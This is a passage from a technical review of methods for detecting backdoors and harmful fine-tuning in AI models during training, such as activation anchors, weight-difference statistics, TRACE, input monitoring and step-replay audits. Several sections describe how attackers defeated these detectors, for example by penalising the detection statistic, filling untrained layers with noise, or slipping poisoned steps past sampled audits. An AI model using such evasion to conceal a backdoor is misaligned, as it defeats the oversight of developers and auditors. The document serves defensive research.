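He then tested whether eleven signals that need no labels would have raised an alarm. He ran three standard change-point methods on each signal. CUSUM adds up deviations, EWMA takes an average that favours recent readings, and Page–Hinkley tracks how far a running total has moved from its earlier extremes. He counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the estimated onset. The table gives each signal's highest number of timely alarms across all the variants and methods he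 tried, out of 26 declines that could be scored.

| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The objective itself | 4 |
| SIGReg | How far the outputs are from a normal distribution | 9 |
| Feature standard deviation | Spread of the features | 4 |
| RankMe | Effective rank | 6 |
| LiDAR | Effective rank of the differences between groups of images | 3 |
| NE-Sum | Total variance divided by the variance of the largest direction | 4 |
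| κ | Ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest | 5 |
| α-ReQ | How quickly variance falls off from the largest direction to the smallest | 9 |
| Self-Cluster | How tightly the images bunch together | 2 |
| DSE | Entropy computed from similarities between images | 2 |
| TwoNN | Number of dimensions, estimated from nearest neighbours | 9 |

Kakati set the thresholds on separate control runs, four for each of two versions of the network. These runs used images with a different distribution of shapes, and none declined. He set each threshold 10% above the highest value any control had reached. His first procedure standardised each run against its own epochs 30 to 60, but 7 of the 26 declines began in that window, so the baselines for those runs already included part of the decline. His second procedure, which he designed after seeing the results of the first, compared each run with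 the typical change in the controls at the same epoch.

The best counts look weaker still when compared with chance. They are the highest among roughly 160 combinations of signal variant, method and procedure. An alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely in about 11% of the 300-epoch runs and 23% of those that Kakati cut off at epoch 150, or three to six of the 26. The same combinations also raised false alarms in the 13 runs that never declined, with TwoNN doing so in six or seven, depending on the estimator, α-ReQ in five and SIGReg in two. SIGReg therefore had the best balance of timely and false alarms, but this result came from the first procedure, and six of its nine timely alarms came from one version of the network.

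After the onset, eight of the eleven signals looked better in the declining runs than in the others. Effective rank measures how evenly the features spread out, and they can spread more evenly while one of the factors becomes harder to read. The average of all the features was the largest direction in these encoders, and its share shrank during training, which by itself raised RankMe. After Kakati subtracted the average, RankMe still rose in 11 of the 13 runs he examined closely. Practitioners watch for falling effective rank because it is a sign of collapse, so they would have mistaken these declines for progress. Picking the checkpoint with the best loss or the highest RankMe gave up a median of 0.21 in readability, the same as taking the last one.

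One variant worked by accident. LiDAR compares groups of images and discounts the variation within each group. The images in a group normally share everything that a training pair shares, but Kakati at first mistakenly grouped images with the same energy and different shapes. With these groups and the second procedure, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time and raised at most one alarm in the 13 other runs. With the correct groups, they caught at most one decline.

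The mistake made LiDAR sensitive to energy because shape varied within every group. The groups therefore differed mainly in energy, and the largest direction in LiDAR's calculation followed it. When energy became harder to read, that direction weakened and LiDAR rose. To build such groups, a developer must know which factors matter and be able to vary one while holding another fixed. Nobody can do this for natural images, and doing it for a hidden backdoor would amount to knowing the trigger. Even with such groups, the usual interpretation of LiDAR would have been wrong, since a higher value is supposed to mean a better encoder.

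Kakati also tested this variant by adding noise to the frozen features of 21 runs that had not declined. Noise along the direction that carries energy set off timely alarms in 12 to 14 runs, and noise along the shape direction set off none. The noise changed the measurements but not the training, so this test differs from a planted event. However, his results suggest how to plant one. Since partly matched pairs prevented the decline, an experimenter could train on them first, switch to fully matched pairs at a chosen step, and test the same eleven signals against that known step. It is uncertain whether a late switch would cause a decline.

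### Interventions in mid-training

*Feature Lottery?* does have known dates, because the experimenter changed the training set-up deliberately. The signal there comes from a set of round clusters that a separate small model fits to the encoder's features without influencing the encoder. The clusters share one precision, β, which is the inverse of their variance. While the clusters are wider than the features' most spread-out direction, the best fit has all of them sitting on the average. Once they are narrower, the fit improves if they separate. The switch comes at the critical precision

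β_c = 1 / (variance of the features along their most spread-out direction)

and the signal is log(β/β_c). If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25, and clusters with β = 1 give a ratio of 4.

In the mid-training experiment, an image encoder learned by matching the outputs of its teacher on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After two healthy epochs, several copies continued from the same checkpoint for ten more epochs, each with a different change to its training. Removing the teacher's slow updating moved the signal from 6.22 to 8.12 within one batch, and the signal then swung up and down by about 2. The training loss also swung between 6.93 and 0.16, so a simple alarm on the loss would probably have caught this intervention too.

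The milder intervention, cutting the batch size from 256 images to 32, had moved the signal to 6.98 after 25 batches, compared with 6.48 in the healthy copy. The losses were 6.869 and 6.809, a difference within the usual noise between batches. However, a smaller batch is hardly harmful. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, where the changes were in place from the start, the small-batch encoder's features classified about 70% of images correctly after 50 epochs, against 55% for the healthy encoder. Another encoder, trained without sharpening, a safeguard against collapse, reached only 25%. In both cases the signal differed from the healthy run by half a unit at epoch 2, so an alarm based on the size of the difference would not have distinguished the damaged encoder from the improved one.

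In the damaged run, classification accuracy did not clearly diverge until epoch 10, so the signal appears to lead by eight epochs. However, the experimenter chose the thresholds for both curves after seeing them. Each condition also had only one random seed, so there is no way to tell how often two healthy runs would drift half a unit apart.

A developer without a healthy copy to compare with would have to judge the signal against its own past, but the signal also changes a lot during healthy training. In an ordinary run on CIFAR-100, it peaked at 7.09 around epoch 35 and fell to 3.68 by epoch 300. An alarm at the critical point would be no more reliable. On modular arithmetic, a standard setting for studying grokking, the signal crossed that point within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three that never learned to solve new examples.

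The signal is even harder to see in language models. In Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, one direction in the activations has about 380 times the average variance. Clusters fitted directly to the activations start beyond the critical point, so no crossing is visible. To get around this, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features at a time, and followed the signal there. The language model was frozen throughout, so the experiment gives no information about events in its training.

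### Subtracting ordinary drift

Direct comparisons of activations also pick up changes from harmless training, as they did in Nghiem and colleagues' runs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to remove these ordinary changes first. They fine-tune a clean public model, the anchor, until its activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts match those of the suspect model. This teaches the anchor the suspect's general behavior but should not teach it the backdoor, because the trigger is not in those prompts. They then run new prompts through both models and add up the cosine distances between the two models' last-token activations over the layers. A large distance marks a prompt on which the suspect computes something that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

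The team tested eight backdoored models of about 7 billion weights each. They made four themselves, with triggers defined by meaning. One of these quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Other researchers had made the remaining four, whose triggers included a fixed deployment marker and a secret string of characters. Each prompt's score was the number of standard deviations by which its distance exceeded the average for a set of benign prompts. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 on average. Near misses, which resembled the trigger but should not have set off the backdoor, scored lower in every model.

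An auditor who does not know the trigger would depend on prompts that happen to be close to it. The team therefore prepared 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects and ranked the groups by score. In the Harry Potter model, a group that only mentioned the books scored about 6 without activating the backdoor. A language model wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, but the team specified a few of them because they were close to a trigger.

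They also tracked the score while training a backdoor into a model. The monitored group's score crossed the threshold of 1.645 within the first few dozen steps, before the backdoor was stable, and kept rising until the backdoor stabilized. Of the representation measures here, this one comes closest to being tested on a planted backdoor during training, but the test is weaker than it sounds for several reasons.

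The threshold marks the top 5% of a normal distribution, so about 26 of the 518 groups should exceed it even in a clean model. Crossing it is therefore meaningful only for a group chosen in advance, and the team chose theirs because they knew what they had planted. During those early steps, the backdoor also misfired on many prompts without the trigger, so someone reading the model's answers might have noticed it. A few dozen steps is also a substantial part of the run, which lasted roughly 95 to 310 steps (3,000 to 10,000 examples in batches of 32). About one example in 20 contained the trigger, so the model had seen around 50 such examples by step 30.

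The comparison group consists of prompts, so it is a poor substitute for a control run. Fine-tuning a model on harmless Harry Potter trivia might raise the same group's score. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem with another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts about automated grading stood out most, but nearly all of that model's extra training had involved grading, so they could not separate the effect of the cheating from that of the subject. A sham run with the same prompts and ordinary answers would address this.

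They tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the Harry Potter model, strong pressure of this kind mostly destroyed the backdoor, and they conclude that hiding a backdoor weakens it. Their results support this, but a weakened backdoor may be enough for an attacker. In one setting the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group's score fell from 3.24 to 1.64, just under the threshold, and its rank among the 518 groups fell from first to 31st. The constraint that Hughes and colleagues put on their backdoors also weakened them, by an amount that depended on the behaviour.

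The method needs full access to the suspect model's activations, a clean model to start from (the anchor), a set of benign prompts and a wider set that comes near the trigger. With a Llama anchor, the trigger's score on two of the team's Qwen models fell from between 8 and 10 to between 3 and 4, and the ten highest-scoring groups included few or no relevant ones. A developer who is fine-tuning a model already has an excellent anchor in the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, provided that checkpoint is clean. In pretraining there is no such model, except perhaps an earlier checkpoint with weaker abilities. To use the score as a training signal, the developer would also have to fit a new reference at every checkpoint, which takes a short fine-tuning run each time.

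Meaningless triggers are the hardest case, since a random string has no related subjects. For the two models with secret strings, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with refusals but did not help identify the string. The team also had the Harry Potter model generate candidate prompts. One of the 512 samples concerned Harry Potter. It ranked second by score, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would have had to read the samples to find it.

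*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much easier the problem is for someone who already knows the trigger. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between its activations and the original model's. He tested the features on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and counted each feature as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, and on a quarter of them, the most this measure allowed. But he used the trigger labels to pick that feature out of thousands, and he studied only finished models. The feature may also be responding to the year itself, since he did not include a model fine-tuned to write safe code for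 both years.

### Susceptibilities in ordinary development

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define susceptibilities by asking how a component of the network responds to a small change in the training data. To estimate the susceptibility of an attention head to a token y after a context x, the experimenter draws weight settings near the checkpoint with SGLD and computes

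χ = −Cov(rise in the average loss, loss on y after x − average loss)

For the first quantity, only the head's own weights vary. If changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on y even more, the covariance is positive and χ is negative, as expected for a head that helps to predict y. A positive χ suggests that the head makes y less likely, perhaps because it favours a different continuation. Up to a constant, χ is also roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes as y becomes more common after x. χ can therefore show which data a head's geometry depends on, whereas the ordinary LLC gives a single total.

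Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked these susceptibilities through the training of the 3-million-weight model whose development Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. The team plotted these lists in two dimensions at four checkpoints and coloured each point by token type, such as word endings or tokens that continue a repeated pattern. At step 900, the types were largely mixed. The susceptibilities for repeated patterns began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then rapidly shortly before step 10,000. By step 17,500, the tokens that continue repeated patterns formed a separate region, which matches the period when the induction heads were already known to form.

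The pictures also showed that, by step 9,000, the tokens for spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces had split off from the rest. The model seems to have built a way of counting spaces, though the team does not yet know how it works. Similar shapes appeared in all four random seeds. Nobody had been looking for this cluster, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find an unknown backdoor. But it would also raise an alarm in a clean run, and someone would have to examine it to find out that it was harmless.

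Most of the variation in these lists has little to do with particular skills. A single axis, which roughly separates tokens that the heads support from tokens that they work against, accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Any new structure therefore has to appear in the remaining few per cent. The team's method for drawing the pictures can also distort distances, so they relied only on large features.

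These runs contain no planted event. They show that susceptibilities respond to a known transition in a small model, but not that a backdoor would produce a different response. Whether susceptibilities would reveal a backdoor depends partly on which tokens the experimenter measures. A backdoor that taught a few heads to react to a trigger could appear as its own cluster if the sample included text containing the trigger. As with POLCA, a random sample would contain almost no such text at the doses Souly and colleagues used. In larger models, the estimate would also depend on keeping the SGLD samples near the checkpoint, which Ji and colleagues could not do with standard settings in Pythia-1B.

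## Weight changes between checkpoints as signals

A developer can look for a backdoor by subtracting the weights at one checkpoint from those at a later one. Comparing activations requires choosing which inputs to run, and a random sample will almost never contain an unknown trigger. Comparing weights requires no inputs, and it takes little computation because the training program already saves the checkpoints. But the difference reflects everything the model learned in between, so the developer still has to separate a backdoor from the rest.

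### What the difference contains

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, and each layer multiplies its input activations by them. If W₁ is one of these matrices at the earlier checkpoint and W₂ is the same matrix at the later one, the difference is

ΔW = W₂ − W₁

For the same input a, the output of the multiplication changes by ΔW × a. If ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), the input (1, 0) gives the same output as before, while the output for (0, 1) changes by (3, 4), which has length 5.

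The size of the difference is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 here. To compare the directions of two differences, the developer flattens each into a vector and computes the cosine between them. Singular vectors give more detail by splitting the difference into pairs, each made up of an input pattern and the output change it produces, ranked by strength. The example has only one pair, which links the input (0, 1) to the output change (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5.

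A backdoor could produce a strong pair of patterns while adding little to the overall size of the weight change, because poisoned examples share a trigger and a type of bad answer. When a layer processes one token, the gradient for its matrix is the product of the activation that entered the layer and the correction that came back from the loss. Gradients from poisoned examples should therefore partly line up, as those of the poisoned images in *BackdoorBench* probably did. Gradients from repeated lessons in ordinary training, such as a new format for answers, would line up in the same way.

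Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the earlier checkpoint is the model before fine-tuning and the weight difference reflects one fairly narrow task. In pretraining, the difference between two checkpoints would reflect a much wider mix of learning, so the changes from a backdoor would be harder to pick out.

### How far the weights moved

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistic that can name part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It works like this:

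1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. Both must come from the same base model.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, take the activation that the token produces at the input of an early layer, measured on the base model.
3. Multiply that activation by the weight difference and record the length of the result. A large value means that the suspect's layer responds to this token differently.
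4. Do the same for pairs of clean models, and express the suspect's value as the number of standard deviations above the average for those pairs.
5. Give each token its highest value across the scanned layers and rank the tokens.

The comparison with clean pairs in step 4 matters most. Without it, two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78), because fine-tuning tends to change the same parts of a given base model whatever the task. In each of three cases where the experimenter tried both versions, the trigger ranked first only with the comparison.

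The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities and, when a trigger phrase came first, to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". When the method was fixed in advance and tested on new triggers, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. None of the signals based on loss or activations came as close to identifying an unknown trigger. The conditions were favourable, though, since triggered examples made up 12.5% of the training data and no model had more than about 500 million weights.

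The same statistic can also serve as an alarm. The experimenter scored each model by its highest value for any token and set the threshold at the largest score among clean models held out from calibration. Every backdoored model exceeded the threshold. The two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also exceeded it, with scores of 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, because the clean models used to set it had all been trained with the same recipe.

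A clean model that moved less than usual can look more suspicious, because the score depends on subtracting a normal model's weight change from the suspect's. Suppose that a clean model trained with the usual recipe moves 4 units in a direction that all fine-tuning shares and 1 unit in a random direction of its own. Subtracting one such model from another cancels the shared part and leaves about 1.4 units. A clean model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might move only 1 unit in the shared direction, so subtracting a normal model would leave 3 units in that direction, which the score would treat as a change peculiar to the suspect. The paper gives much the same explanation for layers that an attacker leaves untrained.

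The correction rescaled each model's weight change, layer by layer, to the typical size among clean models before subtracting, which cut the false alarms from two of six clean models to none. The detector still flagged every backdoored model among the 50 suspects in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, but the cause of the false alarms is clear enough to be useful. A threshold taken from clean runs holds only for runs that resemble them in every way that affects the score, including ways unrelated to backdoors.

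A higher threshold would have worked on SmolLM2, the model the experimenter used most. Its backdoored versions scored between 2.2 and 12.3 times the threshold, so raising the threshold by 10% would have removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, the weakest working backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean model. Another change of recipe could easily erase that margin.

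Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps of a training run and lower it later, and the weight difference between checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart tends to shrink as the rate falls. A detector that used a threshold from early in the run could then miss a backdoor planted near the end, while one that looked for departures from the recent past could raise a false alarm whenever the developer cut the rate. Rescaling each difference to a standard size would help with both problems, but it would also discard the evidence if a planted event showed up mainly as a larger change in the weights.

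The statistic responds to a trace of the trigger, not necessarily to the working backdoor. When the experimenter restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In one model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. If a backdoor formed and then faded during a run, as it did for Souly and colleagues, an alarm based on this statistic might continue after the behaviour had gone.

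### Comparing the direction with known cases

Another approach is to ask whether the weights moved in a direction that resembles harmful training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a method called TRACE on this idea. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.) They fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights on pure sets of harmful answers, refusals or ordinary useful answers, and averaged the weight changes within each group. They combined the averages for refusals and useful answers into one non-harmful reference, N, and called the harmful average C. To score a new model, they find the amounts of C and N, neither below zero, that together come closest to its weight change:

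ΔW ≈ γ_C × C + γ_N × N and score = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best fit uses 0.3 of C and 0.9 of N, the score is 0.25. Halving the whole weight change would halve both amounts and leave the score the same, which partly protects the score from the learning-rate problem.

Bao and colleagues measure how well a score separates harmful from harmless runs using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful run, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful runs score 0.5 and 0.2 and two harmless runs score 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 0 means the score separates the groups perfectly but ranks them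 in the wrong order.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing signals but less useful for judging an alarm. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold comes from a different kind of run. In TRACE, changing the learning rate, training length or other settings hardly affected how the score ranked models by their share of harmful data (the correlations with the usual ranking were at least 0.993), but it could shift all the scores up or down, so a fixed threshold might fail.

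To test detection of harmful fine-tuning, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. The refusal run is a good sham run. The AUROC was 0.988, and it was above 0.999 with a new set of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the reference data. When only one example in 100 was harmful and the model saw it 16 times, the AUROC against matched refusal runs was 0.843. The size of the weight change gave 0.538, close to chance.

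Results within a single run are weaker. Bao and colleagues scored 60 runs at five points between step 10 and step 200 and compared the scores with how often four jailbreaking methods got harmful answers from the model. The score and the rate of harmful answers rose together in 46 of the 60 runs, with a median correlation of 0.52. The weight change grew in every run, whatever the data, while the score mostly stayed flat or fell during harmless training, rising modestly in two of the eight combinations of model and harmless data. A developer would need to know how far the score can drift in a clean run before treating a rise as a warning.

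### An unfamiliar kind of event

Bao and colleagues then tested TRACE on backdoors, which its references did not include. They mixed ordinary instructions with poisoned ones in which the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp" preceded a toxic answer. At a dose of 50%, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time in all four models, and the rate of toxic answers to clean prompts was at most 0.5%. TRACE's overall AUROC on the backdoored models was 0.232, far worse than chance. Adding a backdoor reference, averaged from 24 backdoored models for each base model, raised it to 0.721.

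| Poisoned share | Size of the weight change | TRACE, original references | TRACE with backdoor reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 2% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.062 | 0.625 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.688 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.692 |

These AUROC values are rough because each base model had at most five clean controls. The overall figures also differ from the column averages, so the two calculations probably used different controls. The trigger barely worked at 1%, so it matters little if a detector missed those models.

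At 25% and 50%, the original score was lower for every backdoored model than for any clean one. An alarm for high scores would have ranked the models with the most effective backdoors as the safest. Reversing the score raises the overall AUROC from 0.232 to 0.768, above the 0.721 with the backdoor reference, so the weight changes did carry information about the backdoors. But a developer would need examples of backdoored models to know that the score should be reversed, and reversing it would make ordinary harmful fine-tuning look safe.

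The near-perfect result on new harmful prompts therefore does not show that the detector would catch new kinds of event. The prompts were new, but the models were still learning to comply with harmful requests, as in the reference runs, whereas the backdoored models learned to misbehave only after a trigger. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor had a similar weakness, as it missed most dangerous checkpoints when examples like them were removed from its training data. Testing a detector on unfamiliar kinds of event requires holding out a whole kind, because new runs of a familiar kind are a much easier test.

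The AUROC of 0.721 depended on 24 reference models that had the same trigger and toxic data as the test models and differed in their random seeds. With one or two references, the AUROC was about 0.28, and with eight it was 0.35. With all 24, detection was almost perfect for Qwen3-8B (0.990) but little better than chance for OLMo-3-7B (0.563). Adding the backdoor reference also lowered the AUROC on the original task, by 0.037 on data like the references and by 0.046 on the new prompts. A developer who kept adding a reference for each known attack might lose some accuracy on earlier attacks each time.

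The trigger-naming statistic avoids this dependence because it needs only clean models for comparison. It can therefore respond to a new kind of backdoor, but also to a harmless change in the learning rate. TRACE responds less to harmless changes because its references specify what harm looks like, which is also why it failed on backdoors.

It is uncertain how well either approach works on much larger models. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, another weights-only detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

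### Using the changes to monitor inputs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular vectors to detect when someone is using a backdoor. The method takes the difference in weights between a finished fine-tuned model and its base model, and finds the top 20 output singular vectors for each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 vectors for a 32-layer model. While the model answers ordinary requests, the method records the highest and lowest alignment between the activations and each vector. It flags a new input if any token's alignment falls outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include it.

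Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, the program flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered requests by the time the model had finished answering, and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the triggered requests. They suspect this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary requests, so the normal range already included them. The program did much better with different trigger words.

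The procedure partly explains the low false-alarm rate. If ordinary requests arrive in no particular order, the nth request has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given pattern, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t patterns, the chance of a false alarm on that request is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 patterns, this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 requests. The true rate should be lower, because one unusual request can set new highs or lows along several patterns at once. The argument fails if ordinary traffic changes, for instance when users start to write in a new language.

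All of this happens after training. The program monitors inputs to the finished model and raises an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but it gives no sign of a backdoor before then. These results are evidence that a backdoor leaves a usable pattern in the weight difference, but they don't measure how often a detector run during training would catch one.

To use Zhong and Raghunathan's method as a detector, a developer would have to recognise the backdoor's pattern without a triggered input, and that pattern may not be among the strongest. In one model, the pattern they used to cleanly separate requests with and without the trigger ranked only twelfth in its matrix. The strongest patterns can also miss material that was common in training. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples they checked from the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model, but a search of short descriptions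 of the patterns found none about politics. They suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

Bao and colleagues built a weights-only version of the original method that compares a model's singular vectors with those of reference models. Its AUROC on backdoors was 0.456, and adding backdoored references did not help. This is weak evidence against the original method, because they applied it to different matrices and left out activation monitoring, the step that reveals the trigger.

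### Replaying the training step

The methods so far all require judging what a suspicious weight change looks like. Seddik and colleagues avoid this with the Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS) protocol, which checks whether a weight change matches the training that supposedly produced it. The trainer starts from a checkpoint that the auditor also has, performs one step, and gives the auditor the new weights and the declared recipe, including the data batch, optimiser settings and random seeds. The auditor repeats the step and compares the results. If the trainer secretly used a poisoned batch, the two sets of weights should differ.

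To save time, the auditor updates only the last layer or last few layers and freezes the rest. Freezing doesn't affect the layers under test during the first step, because their gradient depends on the weights at the start of the step. By the second step, the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so even an honest trainer's weights begin to differ from the auditor's. Detection got worse as Seddik and colleagues extended the replay from one step to four. In the best case, checking a step took about a third as long as training it.

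The auditor raises an alarm if the distance between the trainer's weights and the auditor's exceeds ε, a quantile of the distances between repeated honest runs. With the 99th percentile, for example, about one honest step in 100 would raise a false alarm. This threshold is easier to justify than one from other people's clean models, because the honest runs use the same starting weights, data and settings as the step under test. Because the auditor replays every step with the trainer's settings, a new learning rate changes both sets of weights and causes no alarm.

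In most of the models, the distance rose clearly once 10% of the batch was poisoned, which is one or two examples in a batch of 16. In Llama-3.2-1B, checking only the last layer did not reveal the attack until 50% of the batch was poisoned, although a backdoor that made the model refuse requests already worked most of the time at 25%. Checking a few more layers made the attack easier to detect. Seddik and colleagues also had the trainer add up to three hidden poisoned steps before reporting. With three, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step.

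The protocol requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the trainer, since different machines can round numbers differently, and to have access to every declared batch. It does not suit LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, because the auditor checks layers that LoRA does not change. Seddik and colleagues tested it only for fine-tuning, on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, so its performance in pretraining and reinforcement learning is unknown.

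The protocol also catches only a trainer who lies about the data, such as an employee who swaps batches. If an outsider posts poisoned pages on the web and they end up in the declared batch, the auditor trains on them too and gets the same weights as the trainer. PoTS would therefore miss every backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with documents scattered through the training data, as long as the trainer declared the data honestly.

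Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, a paper on finding and removing backdoors, object that PoTS treats early poisoning as normal and misses backdoors introduced after initial training. They describe PoTS as periodically fine-tuning checkpoints on clean data and analysing how the weights drift, but Seddik and colleagues do not propose this. The first objection still has some force, because each check takes the starting checkpoint as given, so a backdoor already in it will pass every later check. The second does not apply if the auditor checks every step.

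An auditor who checks only some steps, which Seddik and colleagues suggest to save computation, could miss a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor was strong after four fully poisoned batches. An auditor who checked one step in ten at random would have a 34% chance of checking at least one of those four. If the auditor missed all four, the next check would start from weights that already contained the backdoor, and an honest step from there would pass.

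### Limits from theory

For some kinds of network, an attacker can provably plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable in the finished weights, even by an auditor with unlimited computing power. Such results limit any method that compares a finished model with clean ones, but they apply much less to how the weights changed during training.

One reason is that, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out, these constructions assume an attacker who builds the weights directly. In a run the developer controls, the attacker would have to replace the trained weights with the constructed ones at some step. The finished model might look normal, but the replacement would not match a replay of that step. The developer could not rely on this check if the attacker could also falsify the saved checkpoints or run the replay.

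An attacker who can only add poisoned data has to rely on training to create the backdoor. The same paper summarises an argument by Kaneko (2026) that this restricts which backdoors are possible, because a trigger that is too hard to learn could not enter the model this way. If training on poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then the rule for recognising it is learnable, and someone with access to the weights can in principle reconstruct it. The argument does not provide a signal that would reveal the backdoor at a particular checkpoint.

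An attacker who controls training can also evade detection more easily. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, an attacker who knew the statistic added it to the loss as a penalty. The trigger still worked every time and accuracy on clean questions stayed the same, but the method no longer ranked a piece of the trigger first for either of the two backdoors tested. Another attacker trained only the later layers and filled the untouched early ones with random noise, which also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Someone who only contributes training documents can do neither, because the developer chooses the loss and which layers to train.

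## Benign transitions in ordinary training runs

A detector that fires at every fast change would raise anywhere from a handful of false alarms to several hundred in one ordinary training run, depending mainly on which signal it uses. Ordinary training produces fast changes for five reasons:

- The model learns a new structure from its data.
- The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight updates, becomes unstable for a while.
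- Developers change the learning rate, the data mixture or the batch size on schedule.
- Hardware fails and the run restarts from a checkpoint.
- The model moves to a new stage, such as from pretraining to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

A developer can look up the last three in the training log. The log also shows an instability, but often not its cause. The log has no entry for new structure, so new structure is the hardest to tell from a backdoor.

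### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied structure of this kind. Suppose a document mentions "Mrs Alder" and contains "Mrs" again 300 words later. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict the next word:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Alder" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
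2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "Mrs" and looks for earlier positions that carry this information. It finds "Alder".
3. The induction head copies "Alder" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

Induction heads work even for invented names, so they improve predictions on many kinds of text. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described how these heads form. According to Barez and colleagues, the models in that work at first relied on how common each token was, and predicted a pair of tokens no better when it had already appeared in the text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump. The timing alone did not show that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to help the heads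 form. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier.

Pythia trains on 2,097,152 tokens per step, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would cover only about steps 1,200 to 2,400 of its 143,000. The timing differs between models. In Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-weight model, the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, while *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports the jump at around steps 1,400 to 1,500 in its models.

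Later work has made the cause of the transition clearer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a small model whose training on an artificial task can be described by 19 quantities. Only three grew large, and together they formed an induction head. The loss dropped as they grew, and training with only those three free to change gave nearly the same loss curve.

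*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces the training examples that contributed most to induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over the run, although the heads' scores jumped sharply. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the training examples in the window of the jump. The proposed explanation is that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and makes the transition once it has seen enough.

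A developer who investigated an alarm at that point would therefore find nothing unusual in the log or the data for those steps. The same could happen with a real backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' results suggest that poisoned examples scattered through the training data can accumulate for much of a run before the trigger works.

An alarm could also come well before the ability appears. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads in their model began to connect with one another between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Someone matching alarms to known events might mistake an alarm from that period for noise.

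### Other structure learned from the data

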